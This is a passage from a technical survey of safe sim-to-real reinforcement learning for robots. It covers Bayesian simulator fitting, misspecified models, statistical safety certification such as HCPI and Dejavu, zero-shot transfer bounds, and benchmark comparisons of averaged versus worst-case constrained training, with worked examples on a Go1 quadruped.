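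For M equally likely simulators, Chen and colleagues' bound on lost reward was MK, where K is the most their constructed policy loses in any simulator. If the fitted distribution instead gives the real simulator a probability of at least α, the same argument gives a bound of K/α. For ten simulators and α = 0.5, the bound falls from 10K to 2K. The bound improves from order M³ to M² for separated simulators, and from order √(M³) to √M without separation. These bounds are for a "sufficiently large" dataset, and the theorems give no formula for how large that is.

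With limited data, the fitted distribution may narrow while its mean is still wrong. Fickinger and colleagues therefore add a bonus for keeping the distribution wide. In tests on a simulated arm with four unknown masses, the bonus reduced the error in the fitted means from 6.19 to 1.44 kg with 20 recorded trajectories, and from 3.35 to 2.28 kg with 40. Although the bonus is meant to keep the distribution wide, it widened the spread for only three of the four masses in each case.

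Consistency concerns only the dynamics, so it does not bound the cost. To bound the cost, an engineer can train on the fitted distribution with the averaged constraint and use the earlier bound for a continuous range, d/μ(B) + Lε, where d is the budget and B is the ball of radius ε around ξ*. If the fitted distribution gives B a probability of 0.5, the first term is twice the budget, and at 0.95 it is about 5% above the budget. But the engineer cannot check this probability from the fitted distribution, because ξ* is unknown.

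Several parameter values may also fit recordings of slow walking equally well. Fickinger and colleagues show that the estimate then approaches the set of distributions that best explain the recorded states and actions. Two distributions in that set can give the same predictions for slow walking but very different costs for a fast turn.

### Policies that update a belief as they act

The robot can also update the belief while it is working. A Bayes-adaptive policy chooses its action from the current state s and the current belief b over simulators. After each step, Bayes' rule turns b into a new belief b′, and the best policy for reward satisfies

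$$V(s,b)=\max_a\;\mathbb E_{\xi\sim b,\;s'\sim\hat p_\xi(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[r(s,a)+\gamma V(s',b')\big]$$

Because b′ appears inside the maximization, an action can be worth taking for the information it gives about ξ. The belief summarizes everything the history shows about ξ, so the policy that attains the maximum is also the best history-dependent policy for the latent MDP. Exact planning is practical only for small problems, since there are infinitely many possible beliefs.

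An adaptive policy can achieve safety results that no single gait can. Suppose the Go1 also has a cautious gait, with a cost of 5 on the easy floors, 8 on the ninth and 20 on wet tile, and the same slip probabilities as before. It walks cautiously for ten steps, then switches to the fast gait if its belief gives the ninth floor and wet tile a combined probability of at most 10%. By Bayes' rule, this condition is met when the robot has slipped at most once in those ten steps. The table omits the small effect of the first ten steps on the cost of a 1,000-step episode.

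| Floor | Fast gait only | Cautious gait only | Adaptive policy | Probability of switching to fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each easy floor | 10 | 5 | 9.6 | 0.91 |
| Ninth floor | 40 | 8 | 20.0 | 0.38 |
| Wet tile | 130 | 20 | 21.2 | 0.01 |

The adaptive policy stays within the budget of 25 on every floor and still walks fast in 91% of episodes on easy floors. It depends on a cautious gait that is safe on every floor and lets the policy identify which floor it is on.

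Han and Feng (2026), in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, developed an approximate version with a safety budget. A network compresses recent transitions into a normal distribution over a "latent context", a short list of numbers that describes the current system. The policy receives the mean of that distribution as an input. A second network predicts the whole distribution of future cost, so the robot can judge an action by its worst outcomes.

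The risk level η sets how much of that distribution counts. At η = 0, the robot uses the mean cost, and at η = 0.8 it uses the average of the worst 20% of outcomes. On deployment, the method works as follows:

1. Start with a high η, because the robot has little information about the real system.
2. At each step, let the policy propose an action. If its predicted cost at the current η is above the budget, adjust the action to reduce that cost.
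3. Use the new transitions to improve the estimate of the latent context.
4. Lower η as the estimate improves, following a schedule calibrated in simulation.

Han and Feng bound the cost without the extra caution by d + L<sub>c</sub>ε(N), where ε(N) is the expected error in the latent context after N transitions and L<sub>c</sub> is the most the cost can change per unit of error. The higher risk level is meant to reduce the cost by at least L<sub>c</sub>ε(N), which would bring the bound back to d.

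The bound assumes that the real system lies within the randomization distribution and that the trained policy meets the budget for every latent context, including the real one. Training adjusts a multiplier using the average cost, so the policy may still exceed the budget in some contexts. The calibration also uses median errors, and about half of the simulated systems have larger ones. The theorem guarantees a suitable risk level only after some minimum number of transitions, so it does not cover the start of deployment.

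The test results are better than these assumptions might suggest. On a simulated navigation task with a budget of 10, all methods met the budget in training. Han and Feng then ran them in 64 new simulators with partly different parameter ranges.

| Method | Cost in the new simulators | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 35.9 | 83.2 |
| SPiDR, which adds a safety margin during training | 11.2 | 43.4 |
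| Latent context only | 10.1 | 54.2 |
| Latent context and adaptive risk | 8.9 | 49.6 |

The latent context produced most of the improvement over plain randomization, and adaptive risk provided the remaining reduction needed to meet the budget. In a simulated driving task with a budget of 20, the full method used 16.8 and domain randomization used 21.6. Braking force in the new simulators was 0.2 to 0.5 times its default, compared with 0.5 to 1.0 in training, so nearly all these systems were outside the training range. Neither task involved real hardware.

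Han and Feng mainly consider a system that stays the same during deployment. A belief built on that assumption can become badly wrong when the system changes. Suppose the Go1 takes 50 steps on carpet without a slip, then 20 on wet tile with ten slips. Bayes' rule, applied as if the floor had been the same throughout, gives the ninth floor a probability of about 81% and wet tile, the current floor, about four in a billion. Han and Feng suggest adding a detector for sudden changes, such as a move from dry to icy pavement.

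### When no simulator is right

The main objection to the Bayesian view is that the real system may not match any ξ. Bayes' rule still produces a posterior, which usually concentrates, as data accumulate, on the simulator that best predicts the recorded transitions. That simulator's safety cost may not be close to the real system's.

Suppose two simulators have equal prior probability. At each step a foot holds, slips slightly or slides far. Only a long slide violates the joint limit, so the cost is the number of long slides in 1,000 steps, and the budget is 25.

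| System | Holds | Slips slightly | Slides far | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 40 |
| Simulator A | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 10 |
| Simulator B | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 50 |

B is closer to the real robot in cost, but A is closer in likelihood because it correctly predicts how often the foot holds. The usual measure of closeness in likelihood is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-likelihood lost by using the wrong model. The divergence is about 0.031 per step for A and 0.083 for B, so the expected log-odds in favor of A grow by 0.052 per step. After 100 typical steps, the odds are about 180 to 1.

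Before any measurements, the mean cost is (10 + 50)/2 = 30, and the averaged constraint correctly rejects the policy. After 100 steps the mean is about 10.2, and the constraint accepts a policy whose cost on the real robot is 40. More data make the engineer more confident in the wrong answer. The new randomization distribution also hardly ever draws B, so further training includes almost no slippery floors.

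Fickinger and colleagues bound the reward lost in such cases. Their bound is the loss in the fitted model plus 2H²Δ, where H is the episode length and Δ is the largest total variation distance between real and simulated next-state distributions. For A and the real robot, Δ is only 0.03, but over 1,000 steps the added term is 60,000, far above the largest possible loss of 1,000. Maximum likelihood also does not minimize Δ, because it gives the most weight to the situations that occur most often in the data.

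A Bayesian can reply by using a wider likelihood, so that each observation counts for less. If every step counts as a tenth of an observation, reaching odds of 180 to 1 takes 1,000 steps instead of 100. This is reasonable when successive steps are similar, but it only delays the concentration on A.

In DROPO, by contrast, adding noise narrows the fitted distribution. Tiboni and colleagues include a noise term for differences that changing ξ cannot explain. If the term is too small, the distribution becomes too wide, because friction, mass and other parameters must account for every difference. If it is too large, the distribution shrinks to a single simulator, because noise accounts for all the differences. They recommend increasing the term until the match between real and simulated trajectories stops improving noticeably.

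Another reply is to keep a minimum spread in the distribution. The offline objective sometimes does this already, because it averages over ξ at every transition. In the two-simulator example, the best fit keeps about 17.5% of the probability on B however much data the engineer collects. The mean cost is then 17, so the policy still satisfies the averaged constraint. The CVaR over the worst fifth of cases is 45, so the policy violates a CVaR constraint. Spread therefore helps only if the constraint gives extra weight to the costly simulators.

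The engineer could also put a robust set around the posterior. If the set allows 0.03 of the probability at each step to move to other outcomes, it includes the real robot. The worst case around A moves this probability to long slides, which raises the cost to 40, so the policy fails. But the engineer cannot learn from the posterior that 0.03 is the right allowance, because its odds only compare A with B.

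Comparing A's predictions directly with the data gives a better warning. In 1,000 steps, A predicts about ten long slides but the real robot has about 40, a difference that chance would almost never produce. This check works only for events that occur in the recordings. Engineers usually record a new robot while it moves slowly and safely, so the data may contain no long slides.

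## The view that only tests on the real system can certify safety

Every guarantee so far rests on an assumption about the gap between the simulators and the real system, and simulation alone cannot confirm that assumption. Deployment also involves one policy on one real system, so some researchers want evidence from that system before they call the policy safe. *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren and colleagues, 2022) cites ordinary engineering practice, in which designers first try autonomous cars on a test track. The researchers want a "certificate" of safety before a robot enters a home with children, for example.

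### What a run of successful trials proves

The simplest evidence is a series of pass-or-fail trials. If a policy fails each independent trial with probability q, it passes n in a row with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence limit is the q that makes this probability 5%:

$$q=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

| Trials, all successful | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
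| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

In the tests by As and colleagues, each Go1 policy ran ten times. Even ten successes would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as about 26%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is at most 1% takes 299 trials without a failure, or 473 if one of them fails. The trials must also resemble later use, because 299 walks on carpet would not show how often the robot fails on wet tile.

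Direct trials also put the robot at risk, because they run a policy that may be unsafe. A policy that fails one time in ten will have its first failure after about ten trials on average, and that failure could break one of the robot's legs. Every retrained policy also needs a new series of trials.

### Judging a policy before it runs

High-confidence policy improvement (HCPI), which Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh introduced in 2015, evaluates a new policy without running it. It needs a record of the behavior of a baseline policy that already operates on the real system. The engineer then uses importance sampling, which gives more weight to the parts of the record in which the baseline happened to act as the new policy would have.

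Suppose the real Go1 violates its joint limit on 4% of long strides and 1% of short ones. The baseline takes long strides half the time, and the candidate would take them 60% of the time. Each recorded long stride gets a weight of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each short stride gets 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The expected weighted average is 0.5 × 1.2 × 4% + 0.5 × 0.8 × 1% = 2.8%, which is exactly the candidate's violation rate. The engineer needs to know how often each policy chooses each stride, but not the 4% and 1% violation rates.

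Over an episode the weights multiply. A cost at step t gets the weight

$$\rho_{0:t}=\prod_{i=0}^{t}\frac{\tilde\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_b(a_i\mid s_i)}$$

where π̃ is the candidate and π<sub>b</sub> the baseline. The probability of an episode also depends on the real dynamics p*, but these are the same for both policies and cancel in the ratio. The calculation therefore does not involve a simulator.

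However, multiplying the weights makes the estimate noisy. If each step's weight is equally likely to be 1.2 or 0.8, the variance of the product after t steps is 1.04ᵗ − 1. That is about 50 after 100 steps and about 10¹⁷ after 1,000, so a few episodes can dominate the estimate. *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018) notes that such heavy tails make confidence intervals hard to estimate. In an experiment in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015), importance sampling could not accept a policy that differed too much from the baseline.

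*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) describes a typical version of HCPI. This version trains a candidate policy on part of the record and mixes it with the baseline in eleven proportions. It then uses the rest of the record to compute a lower confidence limit on each mixture's performance, and returns the mixture with the highest limit. When there are several safety constraints, *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (2021) divides the permitted error probability among them.

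The strength of a safety guarantee depends on the type of confidence limit used. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) calls an algorithm safe if it proposes an inadequate policy with probability at most δ. Algorithms that use exact concentration inequalities meet this definition but need a lot of data. Algorithms that use Student's t-test or the bootstrap need less, but the paper calls them "semi-safe" because these methods are approximate.

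### How Dejavu tests a candidate

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, apply this idea to policies trained in simulation. Their method, Dejavu, works as follows:

1. Train a candidate in simulation, starting from the baseline and with a penalty for moving away from it. Then freeze the candidate.
2. Run the baseline on the real system and record episodes of H steps.
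3. For each episode, compute the weighted cost

$$X=\sum_{t<H}\gamma^t\min(\rho_{0:t},\rho_{\max})\,c_t$$

4. Compute an upper confidence bound on the mean of X. Add the most that the candidate could cost after step H, which is γᴴ/(1 − γ) if the cost per step is at most 1.
5. If the total is within the budget d, deploy the candidate as the new baseline. Otherwise record more episodes and check again, up to a fixed limit.

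Repeated checks would invalidate an ordinary confidence bound, because each one is another chance for a lucky result. Dejavu instead uses a betting confidence sequence, which is valid at every sample size at once. Let Y be X divided by its largest possible value, and consider the hypothesis that the mean of Y is m. A gambler starts with one unit of capital and bets that the values will be lower than m:

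$$K_n=K_{n-1}\big(1+\lambda_n(m-Y_n)\big),\qquad K_0=1$$

The gambler must choose the stake λ<sub>n</sub> before seeing Y<sub>n</sub>. If the mean is m, every bet has an expected gain of zero. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. Reaching 1/α is therefore strong evidence that the mean is below m. The upper bound is the highest m that the bets have not ruled out, so Dejavu approves the candidate once they rule out a mean cost equal to the budget.

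The Go1's budget of 5 and discount factor of 0.99 match one of Tangri and Calliess's benchmark tasks. With their settings, even a candidate that never violates the limit needs 427 recorded episodes to pass the first test. At fifty steps a second, that is almost two and a half hours of walking. If the robot ran the candidate directly, the same test would need only 154 episodes, because it would not have to weight the costs. Using recorded episodes takes more data but avoids running an untested policy on the robot. By Tangri and Calliess's lower bound, a candidate with an expected cost of 2.5, half the budget, needs at least 850 episodes on average. They allow at most 1,024 new episodes per test.

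The cap ρ<sub>max</sub> applies to the whole product of weights. Capping each step's weight at 1 instead, as some learning algorithms do, could hide all the cost the candidate adds over the baseline. Tangri and Calliess also considered the doubly robust estimator, which uses a cost model from simulation to reduce noise. They rejected it because it triples the range of possible values, and a wider range requires more data.

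### One error allowance for unlimited updates

A 1% chance of approving an unsafe policy is low for a single test, but over 100 tests the chance of approving at least one could reach 100%. Dejavu therefore sets one limit on the total chance for the whole life of the system. In the experiments this limit was 7.5%, plus 2.5% for the possibility that the first baseline was unsafe.

The allowance is released in shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on, which sum to 1. Each baseline gets one share for all the candidates tested against its data. The first baseline's share is 3.75%. Half of that goes to the first test, and the rest is held back for later ones. If the first candidate fails, the second gets about 0.94% and the third 0.31%.

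When a candidate passes its test, Dejavu carries that test's allowance over to the next baseline's first test. This is valid because approving a safe policy uses none of the allowance. If the policy was unsafe, the guarantee has already failed, and further errors cannot make it fail again. If every candidate passes, the test level rises from 1.9% to 2.7%, then 3.2%, and eventually approaches 4.8%. Without this recycling, the tenth test's level would be less than 0.07%.

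Dejavu also reuses the recorded episodes after a refusal to test the next candidate. This is valid only if the engineer does not train or choose a candidate using the current baseline's data or test results, though data from earlier baselines are allowed. The engineer therefore cannot use the same recordings both to fit μ, as in the Bayesian methods, and to test the resulting policy.

### Why a poor simulator costs data

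The simulator produces the candidate but has no role in the test, so its errors cannot invalidate the bound. They do affect the slack s, the distance between the candidate's real cost and the budget (ignoring the small correction for steps after H). The number of episodes needed grows roughly as 1/s when the range of X is the main obstacle, and as 1/s² when its variance is.

Suppose a candidate has a cost of 3 in simulation and the budget is 5. If its real cost is 3.5, the slack is 1.5. If the simulator underestimates the cost by more and the real cost is 4.5, the slack is 0.5, and the test needs three to nine times as many episodes. If the real cost is 6, the candidate is unsafe, and Dejavu approves it with probability at most α. With a very bad simulator, Dejavu would therefore refuse many candidates in a row.

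Tangri and Calliess also bound the slack in terms of the distance between real and simulated dynamics, but this bound is loose. With γ = 0.99, an average total variation distance of only 0.0001 per step can reduce the slack by about 1.

### The benchmark results

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three simulated tasks with 20 random seeds each. They used a second simulator with different parameters in place of the real system, and deliberately made the training simulator optimistic.

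| Task | What counts as a violation | Budget | Training simulator | Stand-in for the real system | Mean "real" steps used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetahVelocity | Running faster than 3.21 m/s | 5 | Motor gain 1 | Motor gain 1.1–1.3, up to 10% less mass | 9.57 million |
| PointGoal | Entering a hazard | 8 | Motor gain 1, no delay | Motor gain 1.1–1.3, one-step delay | 8.65 million |
| IcyLake | Stepping on an icy tile | 1.4 | Moves succeed 50% of the time | Moves succeed 30–40% of the time | 0.80 million |

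Dejavu kept unsafe deployments within its allowance on all three tasks and earned more reward than the other safe methods. Those were HCPI, which hardly improved on its first policy, and SPiDR, which adds a penalty where its simulators disagree. Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which trains directly on the real system, earned the most reward but often deployed policies that exceeded the budget. CPO limits only how large a violation can be after each update.

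HCPI's slow progress in these comparisons may come from its candidates as well as its test, because it trained them on real data with CPO. Tangri and Calliess counted SPiDR as using no real data, but they chose its penalty weight through trial deployments in the stand-in systems. Twenty seeds are also too few to confirm a 10% limit at 95% confidence, since even 20 runs without an unsafe deployment would be consistent with a rate of up to 14%.

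The amount of data needed is a bigger obstacle for hardware. The Go1 runs at fifty steps a second, so 9.57 million steps take 53 hours of walking. Tangri and Calliess identify the need for so much data as the main limitation.

### Conditions for the guarantee

The formal guarantee requires that the product of weights never exceed ρ<sub>max</sub>, which was about 2.7 in the experiments, but the cap cut some weights. The capped weights should average 1, but they averaged 0.80 on HalfCheetahVelocity, 0.92 on PointGoal and 0.98 on IcyLake. Cutting weights makes the candidate's cost look lower than it is. If the average were 0.80 at every step, the test could understate the cost by up to 20, four times the budget. The true error is probably much smaller, because the cap removes less weight at early steps, which count most. Still, the good safety record on these tasks is an experimental result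 that the theorem does not fully explain.

The episodes must also be independent, start from the same distribution of states and come from a system whose dynamics do not change. A robot that works all day without resets does not produce independent episodes. If its joints wear or the floor gets wet, recordings made before the change no longer represent the current system.

The baseline must be safe, and it must sometimes take the actions that the candidate would take. Standing still is safe, for example, but data from a robot standing still cannot be reweighted to evaluate a policy that walks. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) points out that, for a deterministic candidate, the weight also drops to zero as soon as the baseline takes a different action, and that the weights cannot be computed at all if the baseline's action probabilities are unknown.

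### Other ways to collect real evidence

Instead of relying on a baseline, engineers can run new policies on the robot cautiously. Kaushik, Arndt and Kyrki (2022), in *SafeAPT*, first build a large collection of policies in simulation, each with a different outcome, such as where a hockey puck stops. They score each policy by its worst safety result over several sampled dynamics. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a value together with its uncertainty, starts from these scores and learns how they change on the real robot. The robot then tries only policies for which

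$$\mu_c(x)-\kappa\,\sigma_c(x)\ge\text{the safety limit}$$

Here μ<sub>c</sub> is the predicted safety score of the policy with outcome x, σ<sub>c</sub> is the standard deviation of that prediction, and κ sets the degree of caution. Every trial updates the model.

On a real arm hitting a puck, SafeAPT had no safety violations in eight runs of 15 episodes. A version that relied on the simulated scores averaged 4.4 violations per run, even though those scores were worst cases over the sampled simulators. This is good evidence for updating on real trials. But the bound on each trial's risk, about 2.3% for κ = 2, holds only if the Gaussian process is accurate, and the first trial depends almost entirely on simulation. In a simulated reaching task, SafeAPT averaged 0.33 violations per 20 episodes.

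An older method reduces the harm a failure can do. Held, McCarthy and colleagues (2017), in *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer*, start a robot arm at low torque and raise the torque limit as evidence accumulates. They assume the possible damage is proportional to torque, so they set the limit by dividing the permitted expected damage by the predicted failure rate. A robot with a predicted failure rate of 10% may use five times the torque of one with a rate of 50%. The prediction starts from the measured rate without a confidence limit, and ten successful runs would make that rate zero. The approach suits arms better than legged robots, which may fall if their torque is too low.

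Hsu and colleagues add a "Lab" stage between simulation and deployment, where the robot trains in more realistic environments. The robot has one policy for the task and a backup policy for avoiding collisions. The backup takes over when a learned safety estimate predicts that the proposed action would make a collision unavoidable. Compared with earlier safe-learning methods, this reduced safety violations by up to 77% in Lab training and 38% in testing.

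The Lab stage also produces a statistical guarantee for new environments drawn from the same distribution as the Lab ones. Hsu and colleagues obtained lower bounds of 70–90% on performance and safety, and they ran a four-legged robot three times in each of ten real indoor spaces. Such a bound needs many environments. With 100 of them, 99% confidence and no fine-tuning, it is about 19 percentage points below the measured result. The Lab environments in this work were simulated, so the guarantee covers a real room only if that room could have come from the same distribution.

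A policy can also stop when the dynamics look unfamiliar. *Learning When to Stop* studies a policy that imitates an expert, learning from the expert's states and actions in the training environment but only the expert's states in the test environment. Its algorithm, SeqRejectron, selects a few "validator" policies that also fit the training demonstrations. The robot follows its main policy as long as all the validators would take the same action, and stops at the first disagreement. For example, the validators might all choose the same action on a dry road but would choose different actions on ice, where the demonstrations don't determine the right one.

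This method allows any change in dynamics. It guarantees that the policy rarely stops in the training environment and that, before stopping in the test environment, it incurs little more loss than the expert would. But the bounds require a lot of data. For 1,000 possible deterministic policies and 95% confidence, limiting both the stopping rate and the relative extra loss to 10% takes about a million expert trajectories in each environment. The guarantee also doesn't cover what happens after the policy stops. A car can often pull over, but a robot that freezes in mid-stride may fall. The method also needs an expert who already operates in the new environment, which is similar to needing a safe baseline.

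### The case for zero-shot transfer

A new kind of robot may have neither a baseline nor an expert. Kaushik and colleagues suggest space or deep-sea missions as one use for SafeAPT, and a small mistake can end such a mission.

Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, derive a guarantee without real trials for systems such as a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. The policy trains on a simplified model in which the drone takes on any commanded tilt at once. On the full system, a separate controller follows the commanded tilt with some delay. If the policy stays safe in the simplified model with probability at least 1 − δ, then on the full system it does so with probability at least

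$$1-\delta-\frac{L}{1-\alpha}\,(e_0+\beta D)$$

In this formula, e₀ is the initial tracking error, D is the upper limit on the total change in the commands, and α and β describe how well the controller follows them. L measures how strongly a wrong tilt affects the drone's movement. With L = 0.5, α = 0.9, e₀ = 0 and βD = 0.02, the guaranteed probability of safety falls by 10 percentage points.

Defenders of real tests can object that this guarantee again depends on assumptions about the gap. It assumes that the simplified model is exactly right whenever the drone has the commanded tilt, and an unmodelled gust of wind would violate that assumption. But the assumptions about tracking are easier to check than a claim about the whole system, because engineers could measure the controller's errors on a test stand before the policy flies.

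Dejavu also depends on zero-shot transfer for its first baseline. For HalfCheetahVelocity and PointGoal, Tangri and Calliess trained the initial policies in simulation with budgets of 0.5 and 1, instead of the real budgets of 5 and 8. They chose these stricter budgets after trying policies under the most adverse "real" conditions, then checked each initial policy by running it for 256 episodes in the stand-in system. An engineer with a new robot would have to run those first episodes without a certificate.

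## Average or worst case: what comparisons show

The averaged constraint permits a policy to exceed its budget in some simulators. Only experiments can show how often trained policies do so and how much reward is lost by preventing it. Most comparisons of averaged and worst-case training record only reward. The best evidence on constraints comes from simulated tests of RAMU, which applies a risk measure at every step, and of optimal-transport training, which shifts the simulator's next states to raise cost.

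### Five tasks with a budget of 100

Queeney and Benosman used five simulated control tasks from the Real-World RL Suite. One task is to swing a pole upright on a moving cart, and the other four are walking and running, each with a two-legged and a four-legged robot. A step counts as a violation if the cart strays too far along its track, a joint of the two-legged robot moves too fast, or a joint of the four-legged robot bends too far. Episodes last 1,000 steps, and a policy may commit up to 100 violations in each. The researchers considered four levels of strictness and chose the strictest at which ordinary constrained training matched, or came closest to, the reward of training without a limit.

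They trained five policies per task with each method, all using the same underlying learning algorithm. They then ran each policy ten times in each of a series of altered simulators, changing one physical parameter per robot. Ordinary constrained training used only the default simulator. One version of domain randomization varied the parameter that the tests would change, and another varied a different parameter. Adversarial training also used only the default simulator, but a second policy, trained to raise the cost, chose the action on a random 5% of training steps.

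Queeney and colleagues reused this design for optimal-transport training and added an adversary that acts on 10% of steps. The two papers report the same figures for the methods they share, so the second extends the first experiment and does not independently confirm it. The table gives reward and cost relative to ordinary constrained training in the same test simulators.

| Training method | Tests within budget | Relative reward | Relative cost |
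|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary constrained training | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Randomization over a different parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| RAMU with a plain mean | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| Randomization over the tested parameter | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| RAMU with a risk measure | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| Adversary on 5% of steps | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |
| Optimal transport | 87% | 1.06 | 0.34 |
| Adversary on 10% of steps | 88% | 0.95 | 0.28 |

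Randomization helped a great deal when it varied the parameter that the tests changed. Policies trained this way earned the highest reward but still exceeded the budget in about a quarter of the tests. Randomizing a different parameter hardly helped. On the cart task, policies trained with varied pole masses exceeded the budget more often than ordinary ones when the tests changed the pole's length.

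The two RAMU rows give the fairest comparison between an average and a more cautious measure, because both versions sample altered next states in the same way. One version takes the plain mean of the results, while the other gives the worst results more weight. The extra weight raised the share of tests within budget from 74% to 80% and reduced the cost, with no loss of reward. Randomizing the right parameter instead of the wrong one made a difference of 21 points, so in these tests the choice of what to vary mattered more than the choice between an average and a cautious measure.

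The smaller gaps in the table are weak evidence, since each row is based on only 25 trained policies. Queeney and colleagues found that optimal transport's lead over randomization, RAMU and the weaker adversary was statistically significant, but neither paper reports a significance test for the four-point gap between randomization and RAMU. The learning algorithm also affects the results. When Queeney and colleagues switched to one that adjusts a multiplier on the constraint, ordinary training met the budget in 62% of tests instead of 51%, and optimal-transport training in 92% instead of 87%.

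### What the randomized policies had already seen

Randomization over the tested parameter covered only the middle half of each test range.

| Robot | Parameter changed in the tests | Test range | Training range | Parameter varied in the "different" version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | Pole length | 0.75–1.25 | 0.875–1.125 | Pole mass |
| Two-legged robot | Torso length | 0.10–0.50 | 0.20–0.40 | Contact friction |
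| Four-legged robot | Torso density | 500–1,500 | 750–1,250 | Contact friction |

If the test values were evenly spaced, about half of them lay outside the training range. The overall figure of 76% then has two possible explanations. The policies may have met the budget in every simulator inside the range and in 52% of those outside it, in which case averaging did no harm and the range was too narrow. Or they may have met it 76% of the time in both groups, in which case averaging hid violations even among the training simulators. Queeney and colleagues' detailed results lend some support to the first explanation. They report that, on the two running tasks, randomized policies did not reliably meet the budget in simulators not used in training.

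Supporters of broad randomization could object that these experiments hardly tested their method. Training varied only one parameter, over a modest range, and the policies had no memory to help them identify the system. Supporters of the worst-case constraint could also object that no method in the table trained against the worst simulator in the randomized range. The adversary changed the robot's actions, and optimal transport changed the next states, so comparing either with randomization changes both the set of disturbances and how training weights them.

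### Newer benchmarks

In the October 2026 benchmark *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues trained a simulated arm to open a drawer, with a budget of 20 per episode for joint-limit violations. (This is a different team from the Chen and colleagues who proved the bounds on transfer loss.) Each test moved one parameter beyond its training range. After randomized training, the arm opened the drawer 99.6% of the time but exceeded the budget in every episode. SPiDR, which penalizes disagreement between simulators, did equally well at the task and kept 84% of its episodes within the budget.

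However, the listed training settings for the randomized policy include no safety cost or budget, while those for SPiDR include both. The result is good evidence that training on varied simulators does not by itself keep a policy within a safety limit. It does not show how well a policy trained on the averaged constraint would have done.

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, compared seven methods for constrained training on eight simulated tasks. They kept the dynamics the same in training and testing, so their results help in judging other comparisons but do not bear directly on the question. They trained every method 20 times and measured how precisely fewer runs would have estimated the final score. The half-width of the 95% confidence interval averaged about 90% of the mean with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five, the number Queeney and Benosman used per task.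 On two tasks, three runs happened to agree and gave a narrower interval than all 20.

Tuning can also change the ranking. On a block-pushing task, Tomilin and colleagues changed one general training setting and raised the reward of three methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81, putting these methods ahead of one that had previously beaten them. Less careful tuning can therefore make a robust method appear worse than randomization, or the reverse.

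### Comparisons that measured only reward

Older comparisons measured only reward and are now mostly of historical interest, but they show that averaged training can be hard to beat. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) presents a test suite built from six simulated robots, each with one, two or three uncertain parameters. Some of the ranges are very wide, such as a humanoid's torso mass, which can vary from 0.1 to 16.

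In a comparison with methods that train an adversary to choose the simulator's parameters or disturb the robot, domain randomization had the best average reward, as expected, since it optimizes the average. It also had a better worst-case reward than one of the adversarial methods on several tasks, although it does not optimize the worst case.

*RobustRLlib* contains a newer result of this kind. In tests on a simulated one-legged hopping robot, a policy trained with domain randomization earned the most reward under changed dynamics and under delayed actions. Its training varied gravity, body shape and motor strength by only 10% and included no delays. But it used a different learning algorithm from the policies trained against an adversary, which may explain part of its lead.

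### Why an approximate worst case can lose to an average

An average over simulators is easy to estimate without bias from a random sample of them. Finding the worst case requires a search, which can fail.

Suppose a robot often breaks its joint limit on very slippery and very sticky floors, but rarely on floors in between. An adversary that changes friction in small steps, starting from slightly above the middle of the range, will move to the sticky end and may stay there. The policy then practises mostly on sticky floors and may remain unsafe on slippery ones. A policy trained with domain randomization practises on both kinds in every large batch.

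Zouitine and colleagues warn that training a policy against an adversary can get stuck in this way, as the gradient methods for robust constrained problems can. One remedy is to train against a population of adversaries, which restores some of the variety that randomization provides.

Noisy estimates can cause the opposite error, as they can with CVaR. Suppose a policy has a true cost of 20 in each of ten simulators, and training estimates each cost with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 10. The mean of the ten estimates is 20 on average, with a standard error of about 3.2, but the highest is about 35 on average. With a budget of 25, a worst-case constraint would usually reject this safe policy, and further training would make it unnecessarily cautious.

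### The price of caution

The five-task experiment gives a rough estimate of how much reward is lost in meeting the budget more often. Compared with randomization over the tested parameter, optimal-transport training met the budget in 11 more tests out of every 100 and earned about 7% less reward. Training with the stronger adversary met it in 12 more and earned about 17% less. Caution does not explain all of this difference, because only randomization used advance knowledge of which parameter the tests would change.

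Optimal-transport training usually earned less reward than ordinary constrained training in the default simulator, but more on average in the altered ones. Caution can therefore reduce reward when the real system matches the default simulator and increase it when the system differs. In their survey, He and Xu similarly consider conservatism useful if the target system is unknown and failure has serious consequences, and wasteful otherwise.

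The loss in reward also depends on the degree of caution. When the adversary acted on 10% of training steps instead of 5%, the share of tests within budget rose from 82% to 88%, but relative reward fell from 1.05 to 0.95. Queeney and Benosman found a similar trade-off on the two running tasks when they enlarged RAMU's random changes to the next state. Tomilin and colleagues varied the budget itself. Reducing it from 25 to 15 lowered reward by substantially more than raising it from 25 to 35 increased it.

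*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that wide randomization can make averaged training overly cautious too, even on the nominal robot. Hamed and colleagues found that a narrow range often improved reward after transfer between simulators, but widening it further could reduce the gain. Widening the range for safety may therefore lower reward.

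### What theory adds for linear systems

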